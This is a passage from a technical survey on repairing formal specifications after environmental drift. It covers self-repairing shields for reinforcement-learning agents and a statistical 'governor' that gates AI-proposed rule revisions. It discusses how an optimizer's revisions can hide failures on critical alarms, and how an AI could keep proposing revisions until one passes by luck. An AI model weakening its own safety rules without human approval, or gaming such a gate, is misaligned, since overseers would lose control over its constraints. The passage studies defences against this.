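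Their algorithm finds several sets of assumptions that work. Under one set, the device never clears, whether or not there is a request. This makes the specification realizable by excluding the behavior that caused the difficulty. Alur and colleagues warn that such an assumption may not match what the designer intended, and they want the user to check each suggestion. A less restrictive set lets the device clear during a request if there was also a request at the previous step.

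Their method also relies on the user to choose which variables the new assumptions may mention. Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, remove this need. Their program computes a logical explanation of why the environment's behaviour conflicts with the guarantees, then negates it to get the new assumptions. The later method of Cavezza and colleagues records which counterstrategies each assumption rules out, and deletes an assumption if the others already rule out all of its counterstrategies. Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019), in *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, offer two algorithms. One can suggest many repairs but sometimes finds none even when repairs exist, while the other always finds a repair if there is one but suggests only one.

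All these methods strengthen the assumptions, which can't help after drift, because a trace that violates an assumption A also violates "A and B" for any B. The learner has to weaken A instead, and the guarantees that depended on A may then become impossible to keep.

A short disturbance may not require revising the specification. Bloem and colleagues describe controllers that keep their guarantees through a limited number of violations of the environment assumptions, as long as those assumptions then hold for long enough to let the system recover. After drift, they may never hold for that long.

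*Adapting Requirements Models to Varying Environments* (Alrajeh, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2020) describes a program that takes the changed environment as given and computes new requirements for it. The new requirements must still achieve the goals that don't depend on the environment, and the program chooses the least costly change. In Jackson's terms, it keeps R (the goals) and derives a new S (the requirements) from the changed E, so it doesn't handle the case where the new environment makes R impossible.

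*Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023) allows the goals to change as well as the assumptions. Its program runs the full revision loop while the system is operating, weakening the assumptions first and the goals only if necessary. The program found a realizable specification that accounted for the unexpected behaviour in almost all of the benchmark cases.

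### The mine pump

A standard example, which researchers have used since the 1980s, shows what can happen when the goals have to give way. Water collects in a mine and a pump removes it. Methane also collects, and running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

- Guarantee 1: G(highwater → X pump). If the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
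- Guarantee 2: G(methane → X ¬pump). If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step.
- Assumption 1: G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater). After two steps of pumping, the water is no longer high. The symbol Y means "at the previous step".
- Assumption 2: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). High water and methane never occur together.

A simple controller meets this specification by turning the pump off after a methane reading, on after a high-water reading, and off otherwise. Later, the sensors report high water and methane at the same step.

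The trace violates assumption 2, so the learner weakens the assumption, in the simplest case by deleting it. The synthesizer then finds that the specification is unrealizable and returns a counterstrategy in which the environment produces high water and methane together. Guarantee 1 then requires the pump to be on and guarantee 2 requires it to be off, so the controller must violate one of them. The learner must weaken a guarantee until this sequence of events no longer forces a violation.

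The learner can do this in two simple ways. It can limit guarantee 1 to times without methane, giving G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump), or limit guarantee 2 to times without high water, giving G(methane ∧ ¬highwater → X ¬pump).

| Sensors report | Original rules | If guarantee 1 gives way | If guarantee 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Either | Either | Either |
| High water only | On | On | On |
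| Methane only | Off | Off | Off |
| Both | On and off | Off, with a risk of flooding | On, with a risk of explosion |

Both repairs are realizable, and they differ only in the last row. Neither is weaker than the other, because each permits an action there that the other forbids. Counting the permitted traces doesn't distinguish them either. Both repairs fix the pump's state in the same three of the four situations and leave it free in the other, so they permit the same number of traces of any given length.

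The choice therefore depends on which accident would be worse, and the formulas don't include that information. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) weakens guarantee 1, on the stated assumption that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. Most people would probably agree, since a flood leaves more time to react than an explosion.

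But the time available depends on the mine. In the simulation that Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues built, methane clears with a probability of one quarter at each step, so an episode lasts four steps on average. At the highest inflow, the water rises by 2 units per step, so it also takes four steps to rise from the alarm level of 10 to the simulated maximum of 18. In a mine with people below and a pump designed not to ignite gas, an engineer might reasonably choose the other repair.

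### Which repairs are better than others

Some repairs are worse than others in any application. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel compare weakening rules with deleting them. If the program deletes guarantee 1, the synthesizer builds a controller that never pumps. If it deletes guarantee 2, the controller pumps all the time. Either way, the mine loses a protection in ordinary conditions because of a conflict that arises only when water and methane occur together.

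Their learner can weaken a rule of the form "always, if A then B" by adding a condition to A, adding an alternative to B, or letting B happen eventually instead of immediately. The third option needs care in a physical system because "eventually" sets no deadline, so a pump could satisfy the weakened rule even if it started after the mine had flooded.

A program that stops at the first repair it finds may discard more of the specification than necessary. For example, an arbiter that controls a communication link shared by two devices must eventually answer every request and must not grant access while the link is locked. The original specification assumes that the link is never locked. When a lock occurs, the method of Buckworth and colleagues drops both this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked link. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel point out that the weaker assumption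 "the link is unlocked infinitely often" would have preserved every guarantee, because the arbiter can wait.

In *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2023), Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues try to offer a wider choice of repairs. Their program repeatedly mutates and recombines formulas, keeping versions that are realizable and close to the original in both wording and permitted behaviour. For an arbiter with no assumptions, it can produce one repair that keeps the rule about locks by assuming the lock keeps opening, and another that drops the rule. Both are close to the original, and Brizzio and colleagues say that a domain expert has to decide which repairs are acceptable.

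Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel rank repairs by strength. If two repairs have the same assumptions, they prefer the one with the stronger guarantees. If two have the same guarantees, they prefer the one with the stronger assumptions, because their program starts with an assumption that has failed and removes as little as possible. Chatterjee and colleagues and most later researchers instead look for the weakest assumption that works, since they start with too few assumptions and add as little as possible.

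The argument for caution is that weakening an assumption too far in one step can rule out better options later. In one of their examples, the original assumption is that a signal a is always on. When this fails, replacing it with either "a or b is always on" or "a is on infinitely often" keeps all the guarantees. The strongest GR(1) assumption they could find that covers both cases is "a or b is on infinitely often", and it makes the specification unrealizable. A program that weakened the assumption this far after the first failure would have to give up a guarantee unnecessarily.

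The argument against a narrow repair is that it will soon fail again if the environment really has changed. After drift, the first violation is often followed by others. A team with good evidence about the new conditions should use it to decide how far to weaken the assumption, instead of automatically making the smallest change.

When two repairs have incomparable guarantees, as with the mine pump, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel say that the program should keep both and let an informed person choose. They argue that a person would keep the methane rule, to avoid a potentially catastrophic explosion. In their test, however, the program merges its best candidates into a single specification for the mine pump instead of offering a choice, which they welcome as "bypassing the necessity of stakeholder involvement".

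The specification they print keeps guarantee 1 in full but adds an exception to guarantee 2. After a methane reading, the pump may still run if methane and high water are both present at the next step. They report that the repair preserves the original guarantees, but this exception weakens the methane rule. The program made the choice they argued against, and its ranking could not have revealed this because it treats the two rules alike.

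### Shields that repair themselves

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues apply the loop to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their shield replaces only actions that would take the system out of the winning region, so the agent is still free, for instance, to pump early while electricity is cheap, which the simple controller above would never do.

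A separate program checks every step against the assumptions. When one fails, the system pauses the agent, repairs the specification, builds a new shield and resumes. The learner and synthesizer are existing programs, ILASP and Spectra, and the repair method comes from Buckworth and colleagues. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues state four properties of every repair:

1. The trace that triggered the repair satisfies the new assumptions.
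2. The new specification is realizable.
3. Every trace that satisfied the old assumptions satisfies the new ones.
4. Every trace that satisfied the old guarantees satisfies the new ones.

The paper concludes that the agent will always have a permitted action after a repair, so it can continue from its current state. This is an advantage over an ordinary shield, which may have no action to allow because every action breaks some rule.

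None of the four properties requires the new guarantees to be good enough. A guarantee that permits everything would satisfy the fourth, although the program accepts one only if every stronger repair fails. The third and fourth properties also mean that repairs can only loosen the rules, so a goal that the program drops when conditions are bad stays dropped after they improve. The underwater vehicle described earlier could return to its ideal requirement, and a self-repairing shield would need a similar ability.

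### The two experiments

In the first experiment, agents controlled the simulated mine pump. The reward consisted of penalties for electricity use, switching the pump and high water, so all the scores are negative. The researchers trained the agents for 200,000 steps in a mine where methane and high water never coincided, then tested them in one where they sometimes did. Most agents used DQN, a common learning method that estimates the value of each action. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian discourage unsafe behaviour during training but don't block any actions.

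| Controller or agent | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| DQN without a shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| DQN with a fixed shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| CPO | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
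| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |

Only the adaptive shield combined full compliance with a good reward. The fixed shield enforced both guarantees where it could and otherwise did not restrict the agent. Two other fixed shields, which each enforced only one guarantee, also scored 0.00. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned safe behavior in the training mine, but it didn't carry over to the new one.

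The fixed controller with the repaired rules also scored 1.00, so full compliance doesn't require repair at run time if someone has already corrected the rules. It earned less because it followed one rigid plan. The experiment didn't include a DQN agent with a shield that engineers had repaired in advance, which would have been a useful comparison.

The second experiment used *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that a full tank holds 64 units of oxygen and loses one unit per step. In deployment, the oxygen fell twice as fast once it reached 48 units. The agents trained for 10 million steps with PPO, a standard learning method.

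| Agent | Success in deployment | Reward in training | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 0.00 | 142 | 0 |
| PPO with a fixed shield | 0.00 | 224 | 0 |
| PPO with a shield repaired in advance | 1.00 | 262 | 76 |
| PPO with the adaptive shield | 1.00 | 225 | 59 |
| CPO | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 20 | 22 |

The shield repaired in advance did at least as well as the adaptive one. Each had only five training runs, so the difference in reward could easily be due to chance. The adaptive shield's advantage is that nobody had to know about the faster oxygen loss beforehand.

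To make the specification realizable again, the program deleted two goals, which were to keep rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. The submarine could no longer survive those rescues. The specification assumes that once the faster loss begins it never stops, so a full tank lasts 32 steps. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a return trip takes 34 steps to the divers at depth 68 and 46 steps to those at depth 92. A return trip to the next deepest level, at depth 44, takes 22 steps, so that rescue is still possible.

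### Success by the repaired rules

In both experiments, the scores depend on how the specification was repaired. For the mine pump, a run succeeds if it obeys the repaired guarantees, which require pumping only when there is no methane. A run therefore counts as a success even if the mine floods while methane is present and the pump is off. If the researchers had weakened the methane rule instead, that run would have been a failure. The fixed shield failed because its agent pumped in methane while the water was high, which a weaker methane rule would have permitted.

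Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues could not have used the original guarantees, because no controller can satisfy both when water and methane coincide. They had to choose a new standard, and theirs is sensible. But a score of 1.00 shows only that the shield enforced the rules it was given, not that those rules were right.

In *Seaquest*, success means only that the submarine never runs out of oxygen. An agent that stayed near the surface and rescued nobody would score 1.00, and CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with rewards of about 20, may have come close to doing this. The score also doesn't reflect the loss of the two rescue goals. This hardly matters in a game, but the operators of a real rescue vehicle would want to know at once that it had stopped going to the deepest casualties.

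The log records the violated assumption and every rule that the program deleted or weakened. This is an advantage over retraining a network, where nobody can read off what has changed. But the repair happens "online and autonomously", so the new shield takes control without human approval and before anyone reads the log.

### Learning from one trace

The loop rejects an assumption after a single contradictory trace, which is logically valid if the trace is accurate. But a methane sensor that sticks for one step would produce the same violation as a real leak during a flood, and the program would weaken the pumping rule even though the mine hadn't changed. Since repairs never tighten the rules, fixing the sensor wouldn't restore the old rule. The loop doesn't require more evidence before accepting a revision, though a team could add that requirement.

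A repair can also fit one trace too closely. In the trace that Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel used for the mine pump, the pump happened to be off when water and methane coincided. Their program's new assumption is that the two never coincide while the pump is on. This accounts for the trace, but methane doesn't depend on the pump in that way. A controller could even violate the assumption itself by starting the pump when both are present, and it would then have no further obligations.

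The *Seaquest* repair was similarly narrow. The specification had a separate assumption for each oxygen level that the faster loss doesn't begin there. According to the log, the program deleted only the assumption for level 49, because that level was just before the change. If the faster loss began at level 30 on the next dive, the system would need another repair.

The program could describe the change only because engineers had already included a variable for faster oxygen loss. GR(1) needs a finite list of variables, and the learner can't add new ones. If the submarine had started to leak at a rate that depended on its speed, no combination of the existing variables would have expressed this properly. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that systems with complicated continuous motion may be hard to describe in on-off variables, and suggest STL as a possible extension.

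Some false assumptions never produce a counterexample. In an extended version of the mine pump, the controller must always eventually clear high water. It can do this only under the fairness assumption that methane keeps disappearing for at least two steps at a time. If methane fills the mine permanently, the assumption is false, but no finite recording can violate it because the gas might still clear later. The checker can warn that the methane hasn't cleared for a long time, but the warning doesn't trigger a repair.

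### Cost and the case for repairing in advance

A thorough search takes a lot of computation. The mine pump has only three on-off variables, but Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel's program examined 4,571 candidate specifications, of which 3,762 were realizable. They conclude that their method is too slow to use while a system is running. The adaptive shield avoids this search by producing only one repair, although Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues expect even that to become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs. A system that repairs itself during operation is therefore likely to produce a single repair, without the alternatives a person would need to see.

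Engineers can restrict which parts of a specification a repair may change. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) allows repairs to change assumptions about the effects of a robot's own skills, but not "hard" assumptions. The same idea would work for guarantees. If engineers protect the methane rule, the learner has to weaken the pumping rule. But if they protect both rules, no repair is possible, so they still have to decide in advance which one matters more.

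Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel suggest running the search before anything goes wrong, by predicting likely violations and preparing a specification for each. This seems the best use of the loop. Negating every doubtful assumption, as van Lamsweerde advises, would produce the list of violations, the program would work out the possible repairs, and people would have time to choose between them. For the mine pump, somebody would have had to decide before installation what the pump should do when water and methane are both present.

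Advance preparation covers only the violations that somebody anticipated. For others, the system could stop and wait for a person, just as the adaptive shield already pauses its agent during a repair. But the pump is either on or off during the wait, so someone has to choose which in advance.

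## Testing a proposed revision before it takes effect

A self-repairing shield enforces its new specification as soon as a synthesizer accepts it, even if the only evidence is one trace. A more cautious design keeps the old specification in force while a separate program tests the proposed one. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) describes such a program, called the governor. An AI proposes revisions, and the governor accepts or rejects them by fixed rules that don't depend on how the AI works or how good it is.

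Lanotte's main example is a hospital monitor. An alarm sounds when a patient's blood oxygen falls, and staff must record an intervention between 1 and 3 time units later in at least 90 percent of cases. Each alarm creates an obligation, which staff either meet or miss. Suppose conditions on the ward change, the monitor starts to report many misses, and the AI proposes extending the deadline from 3 time units to 8.

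### What a revision may change

Before deployment, the designer divides the rule into a protected core, which no revision may touch, and parts that can adapt:

- The trigger is "a critical alarm, or any other alarm that the adaptive part covers". Critical alarms are those for which the clinical protocol requires escalation.
- The response is "a recorded intervention, and anything else that the adaptive part requires".
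- The numbers are the required success rate and the earliest and latest response times. The designer fixes which combinations are permitted.

A revision may change one of the two adaptive parts, the numbers, or both. No revision can exempt a critical alarm, because the trigger contains "or", and none can count a response without an intervention, because the response contains "and". Lanotte proves that both limits hold after any number of revisions. In the case study, a second proposal would have removed the intervention from the rule, and the governor rejected it before using any data.

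A revision can move the rule's numbers in either direction within the designer's limits, so it can weaken the rule as far as those limits allow. A designer might respond by putting more conditions into the core. But no revision can relax a condition in the core, and Lanotte warns that a core with too many conditions leaves no admissible revisions.

### Why the evidence has to be new

After checking the form of a proposal, the governor tests whether the system meets the proposal often enough. The governor can't use the data the AI used to choose the proposal, because the AI will tend to pick whichever candidate was luckiest on those data. Suppose the AI tries eight candidates, each with a true success rate of 89 percent, and tests each on a separate set of 100 cases. The best of the eight will score 90 percent or more about 99 times in 100.

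The governor therefore fixes the candidate rule first and counts only alarms that sound afterwards. The old rule stays in force during the test while the governor checks whether each response would also have met the new one. It counts an alarm only after the whole response window has passed. A success can be visible after one time unit, but a miss can't be confirmed until eight have passed, so counting successes as they arrived would inflate the success rate.

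A team can test a revised monitor in parallel with the current one because a monitor only observes. To collect comparable evidence for a revised shield, the team would need a simulator or a limited trial, because nobody can see how the new shield would perform while the old one is still blocking actions.

### A bound that stays valid under repeated checking

The governor checks the results after every completed case and accepts the candidate as soon as they are good enough. This is risky with an ordinary statistical test, because a mediocre candidate that gets many checks will probably look good at one of them. Lanotte uses a lower confidence bound that allows for all the checks together:

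L = p̂ − √( ln(1/δ_q) / 2q ), where δ_q = 6δ / (π²q²)

Here q is the number of completed cases, p̂ is the share of them that succeeded, and δ is the chance of error the designer will tolerate. The formula takes the success rate so far and subtracts a margin, √(log(1/δ_q) / (2q)), which shrinks as cases accumulate.

δ_q is the share of the tolerated error that goes to the check after q cases. These shares are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. That series sums to π²/6, so the factor 6/π² makes the shares add up to δ. The probability that the bound is too high at one or more checks is therefore at most δ.

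With δ at 1.25 percent, a flawless record gives these bounds:

| Cases, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 73.5% |
| 500 | 86.8% |
| 928 | 90.0% |
| 5,000 | 95.3% |

The bound applies to the average, over the sampled cases, of each case's chance of success given what came before it. It doesn't assume that the success rate is constant or that the cases are independent.

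Lanotte compared several methods on simulated candidates, with 1,000 runs for each success rate and a threshold of 90 percent. At a true success rate of 89.9 percent, putting the AI's choice into force immediately meant accepting the candidate every time. An ordinary test, checked repeatedly, accepted it in 190 of the 1,000 runs, and Lanotte's bound never accepted it. But at a true rate of 98 percent, Lanotte's bound typically took 1,461 cases to accept the candidate, compared with 54 for the ordinary test.

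### One error budget for all future revisions

If each revision had its own 5 percent chance of wrongful acceptance, a system that kept revising itself would probably accept a bad revision eventually. Lanotte sets a single limit on the chance of wrongful acceptance over the system's whole life and divides it among the revisions. If the limit is 5 percent, the first revision gets 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent, and each later one half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 5 percent. The governor also splits each revision's share between two tests, one on all cases and one on critical cases. Each test of the first revision therefore gets 1.25 percent, the figure shown in the table.

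Over the whole sequence, the governor has at least a 95 percent probability of never activating a revision whose true average success rate on the tested cases was below the threshold. This guarantee holds for any AI, provided that the governor fixes the candidate before seeing the test results.

Later revisions need more evidence because their share of the budget is smaller, but the number of cases required grows slowly. The tenth would need 1,271 flawless critical cases, compared with 928 for the first. The smaller share is a bigger problem when evidence is limited. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar gate for AI systems that modify themselves in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They calculated that a test with at most 512 observations would recognise a modest but real improvement 28.7 percent of the time with the full 5 percent allowance, but only 4.6 percent of the time with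 the tenth attempt's share.

### How a good average hides a failing group

A protected core ensures that critical alarms remain subject to the rule but doesn't ensure that anyone answers them. Lanotte's case study shows how an overall success rate can conceal this:

| Alarms | Share of all alarms | Answered in time | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |
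| Other | 90% | 99% | 89.1% |
| All | 100% | | 95.1% |

The overall rate is well above the 90 percent threshold, although staff miss two in five critical alarms. If critical alarms make up less than a tenth of the total, staff could ignore all of them and still reach 90 percent overall.

Lanotte's remedy requires two bounds to pass, one for all alarms and one for critical alarms alone. The designer sets the threshold for critical alarms, and no revision can lower it. In a simulation of 30,000 alarms with these success rates, a governor with only the overall test accepted the 8-unit deadline after 3,321 cases, while one with the joint test never accepted it.

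If the revision is rejected, the old monitor keeps reporting missed deadlines, which gives the hospital a reason to find out why staff are late. Rejection doesn't help the patients directly. Any response within 3 time units is also within 8, so the ward handles critical alarms no better under the old rule than under the new one.

In another experiment, one fifth of the cases were critical, all noncritical cases succeeded, and the success rate on critical cases was varied. Both thresholds were 90 percent, with 100 runs at each success rate.

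| Success on critical cases | Runs accepted, overall test only | Runs accepted, joint test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 |
| 88% | 100 | 0 |
| 92% | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 |

The joint test made no wrongful acceptances, but at 92 percent it also failed to accept a candidate that was good enough.

The last experiment followed the AI through repeated revisions. Critical cases made up 30 percent of all cases, and their success rate fell in stages from 99 percent to 97, 80 and 55 percent. With only the overall test, the governor accepted an average of 4.82 revisions per history, and in 27 of 100 histories it accepted at least one while the critical success rate was below 90 percent. With the joint test, it accepted an average of 2.68 and never accepted one while that rate was below 90 percent.

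The AI in these experiments was a small model that ranked candidates by their predicted overall success and never received the critical rate. The failure did not require a malicious AI, because an ordinary optimizer will produce it whenever its measure leaves out the group that matters.

### A revision can pass and still be too weak

The governor tests whether the system meets the proposed rule, and a weaker rule is easier to meet. Suppose staff answer 99 percent of critical alarms within 8 time units, but patients begin to suffer harm after 5. An 8-unit deadline would pass both tests. Only the designer's range of permitted numbers could exclude it, so that range needs to be based on medical evidence about how long patients can wait. If the designer sets a wide range to give the AI more flexibility, the governor will certify whatever performance the ward achieves within that range, much as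 a miner would.

Fixed limits prevent a gradual decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer whose updates to a diagnostic program could score no more than 5 percentage points below the last approved version on either of two accuracy measures. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every update met the requirement, but each pair left both measures 1.25 points lower. Feng and colleagues prevented this "bio-creep" by comparing each update with every version approved so far. Lanotte's governor relies on the designer's fixed limits, which work like the underwater vehicle's minimal requirement.

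The test also makes it difficult to strengthen a rule. If doctors decide that staff must respond within 2 time units, and staff currently do so in 70 percent of cases, the governor will reject the new deadline because the ward doesn't already meet it. That makes sense for a rule meant to describe normal operation, but not for one meant to improve it. Even restoring the deadline from 8 time units to 3 would require evidence that staff already respond within 3. A rule that demands better performance than the system now delivers has to be introduced through a different procedure.

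### Obligations that are open when the rule changes

Some alarms will still be unanswered when a revision takes effect. Lanotte judges each by the version in force when it sounded. Suppose an alarm sounds under the 3-unit deadline, the 8-unit deadline takes effect 2 time units later, and staff respond 6 units after the alarm. The governor records a miss. If it applied the new deadline, the response would count as on time.

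This choice also keeps a rule's success rate from depending on when later revisions arrive. If those revisions could change the outcome of an alarm, the bound would no longer apply to a fixed rate.

Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, instead edit the running monitor. Their example is a set of body sensors on a patient. When a central hub requests data, the thermometer must reply within 2 seconds, and the pulse sensor within 2 seconds after that. The monitor is a small state machine that records how far the exchange has gone. When a person changes the requirement, the program edits the state machine but keeps its current state, so it still records which sensors have replied. Starting a new monitor would lose that record and leave the current exchange unchecked. Editing is also faster, taking 1.01 milliseconds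 on a small microcontroller, compared with 5.11 for replacing the monitor.

A new deadline in this system applies immediately to requests that are already waiting. If someone shortens the limit from 3 seconds to 2 when a request has been waiting for 2.5 seconds, the monitor reports a violation at once. If someone lengthens the limit, a late sensor gets extra time. Carwehl and colleagues found that their monitors classified all 180 test traces correctly when the requirement stayed the same. They couldn't test correctness after a change because no benchmark gives the right answer for that case, which depends on someone choosing which version of the requirement applies.

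Lanotte's rule is better for record-keeping, since nobody can excuse a failure afterwards by changing the deadline. Its drawback is the delay when a change responds to a newly discovered danger. That delay hardly matters with a window of 8 time units, but if a manufacturer learns that brakes need servicing within 30 days instead of 90, a car whose service fell due yesterday shouldn't keep the old deadline. The monitor could record the outcome under the old version and raise an alert under the new one. A monitor can also combine the two approaches by preserving its progress, as Carwehl and colleagues propose, while storing the version that applies to each obligation.

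Recording old obligations in a monitor doesn't make the system fulfil them. In *Live Synthesis*, Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021) require the replacement controller to do so. In their example, a satellite collects measurements from several base stations on Mars and sends back instructions. When one station fails, engineers remove it from the specification and synthesize a new controller. If another station is still waiting for an instruction from the old controller, the new one must send it as well as meet its own specification. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) similarly distinguishes an agent's ongoing duties, which apply from the beginning, from tasks it receives while working, which apply only from the moment someone assigns them.

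### What the simulations leave open

All of Lanotte's experiments use simulated data, and the success rates in the alarm study were not estimated from patients. The experiments therefore don't show how often real systems have masked failures, or how often the joint test would delay a useful revision. The case for testing critical events separately doesn't depend on real data, because the masked failure follows from arithmetic. The result of 0 in 100 histories depends on the rates Lanotte chose, which fell from 97 to 80 percent in one step. A slow decline from 91 to 89 percent would be a harder test.

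### The certificate covers only the past

Lanotte is clear that the guarantee covers only the cases in the test sample, not future ones. Two hospitals could produce identical data until the revision is accepted and then diverge. Extending the guarantee to future cases requires assuming that conditions will stay much the same, which is a strong assumption when the system is revising its rules because conditions changed.

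Even the sample can mix cases from old and new conditions. Suppose it contains 6,000 critical cases with a success rate of 97 percent, followed by 1,000 at 80 percent. The average is 94.6 percent and the lower bound is just above 90, so the candidate would pass the critical test although staff are now missing one critical alarm in five. This would not be an error under the terms of the guarantee. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own gate, noting that dividing time into periods with separate budgets doesn't solve the problem of changing data.

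Adopting the revision can also change how staff behave. During the test, staff work to a 3-unit deadline while the governor measures how often they respond within 8. Once the official deadline is 8, some may respond more slowly. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, treats this as the central difficulty for AI agents that update themselves, since each update alters the data later used to judge the agent. Sengupta's design widens the confidence margin to allow for this effect, but the main tests omitted that component because it took too long to run.

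Other approaches make stronger assumptions about the data. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), earlier methods for controlling errors over a series of updates work only if the data follow one distribution throughout. Lanotte avoids that assumption by guaranteeing less. The practical solution is to keep measuring the critical rate after the revision takes effect and have a plan in case it drops. The governor has no such plan. Its drift detector can only prompt another proposal, and the accepted version stays in force until a successor passes the tests.

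### Too few critical cases

For the first revision, the critical test needs at least 928 critical cases with no misses. That takes about 9,280 alarms if 10 percent are critical, and about 92,800 if 1 percent are. In the 1 percent case, a ward with 50 alarms a day would need about five years, by which time the conditions that prompted the revision may have changed again. Real staff also miss some alarms. With a true success rate of 95 percent, the joint test typically needed 4,177 critical cases.

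A sharper bound would reduce the number of cases needed. Lanotte's margin depends only on the number of cases, so it is equally wide for flawless and erratic records. Lanotte notes that any sharper bound with the same coverage could replace it. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a bound whose margin shrinks when the results vary little, and it also allows the success rate to change over time. With the same tolerated error, it would certify 90 percent after fewer than 200 flawless cases. Chugg and Ramdas (2025) derive another bound of this type in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, which is narrower except at extremely large sample sizes.

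No formula can remove the difficulty completely. Staff who answer exactly 90 percent of critical alarms have a 1.2 percent chance of answering 42 in a row, so even a test run only once needs at least 42 alarms. For events that happen a few times a year, such as a fire in an operating theatre, waiting for evidence isn't feasible.

Simulation might supply the missing evidence on critical cases, and Lanotte would allow this if the model's own error counts against the budget. But a model can be accurate overall and badly wrong about a rare group. If 1 percent of alarms are critical, an overall error of half a percentage point could come entirely from them, and the estimated rate for critical alarms would then be wrong by 50 points. The model would have to be checked on critical cases, which are scarce. For very rare events, it may be better to prevent the AI from changing the deadline and let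 people change it on other grounds.

### A failed candidate can block all others

The governor tests only one candidate for each active version. If the AI proposes a poor one, the test never ends, so the governor can't test a better one. A good candidate can also remain uncertified, because at a critical success rate of 92 percent, certification would take roughly 32,000 critical cases, more than the experiment supplied.

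Every candidate revision has to pass the test on critical cases, so this requirement can also delay unrelated changes. While staff are answering only 60 percent of critical alarms, the governor will reject a revision that just adds a new type of ordinary alarm.

A time limit for each candidate would help, but every new attempt needs a share of the error budget. Wu and colleagues number all attempts, including failed and interrupted ones, and reserve each share before any results come in. Otherwise an AI could keep proposing revisions until one passed by luck. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence available to each attempt is limited, the expected number of acceptances over an unlimited lifetime is finite, so the system would eventually stop adapting.

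Feng and colleagues call this problem "alpha-death". They limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 rounds, instead of over the system's whole life. When an attempt leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again. The system can then keep adapting indefinitely, but over a long life it will probably accept some bad revisions. For a hospital that already reviews its alarm rules every year, a budget that renews at each review seems a sensible compromise.

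### When the core itself goes out of date

The governor's guarantees depend on a core that people wrote before deployment, and drift can affect that core too. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that checks that a component named Encryptor processes every message before the system sends it. If an update replaces Encryptor with CryptoEngine, which does the same job, the requirement still applies, but the monitor may no longer recognise the step that satisfies it. The paper proposes looking for a new action that regularly occurs between the same neighbouring steps as the old one. This yields plausible candidates, but a component that only compressed messages at the same point would also match.

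In the hospital, new equipment might stop labelling alarms as critical. The governor would then have no critical cases to test and would accept no revisions, which is a safe way to fail. It is more dangerous if only some wards get the new equipment and staff there respond slowly. Without the labels, those wards' critical alarms count as ordinary ones. The critical rate then covers only the other wards, so it looks acceptable and the joint test can no longer detect the failure. Comparing the number of critical alarms with the number in patients' records would reveal the missing labels, but the governor does not make that comparison.

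The names may also stay correct while the judgement behind them changes, for instance if new research shows that a type of alarm once thought minor often precedes cardiac arrest. No revision can add it to the core. The AI could make sure the adaptive part of the trigger covers it, but a later revision could remove it, and the separate critical test would never include it. Someone has to write a new core outside the governor's procedure. Wu and colleagues sensibly specify that a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't authorize such a change. The new core needs its own justification, and the hospital has to start collecting evidence again.

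## Whether reviewers can judge a revised specification

A person has to approve the revision when critical cases are too rare for a statistical test or when the protected core itself has to change. This approval is useful only if the reviewer understands what the new formula allows and notices how it differs from the old one. Researchers have tested people's understanding directly, with discouraging results, but the evidence on noticing changes is mostly indirect.

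### A game of capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as easy for humans to interpret, but none had tested this on anyone but its own authors. So they ran an experiment with 62 adults, some of them public volunteers and others from formal methods research groups.

The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant judged 30 cases, each consisting of a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, and chose one of three answers:

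- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

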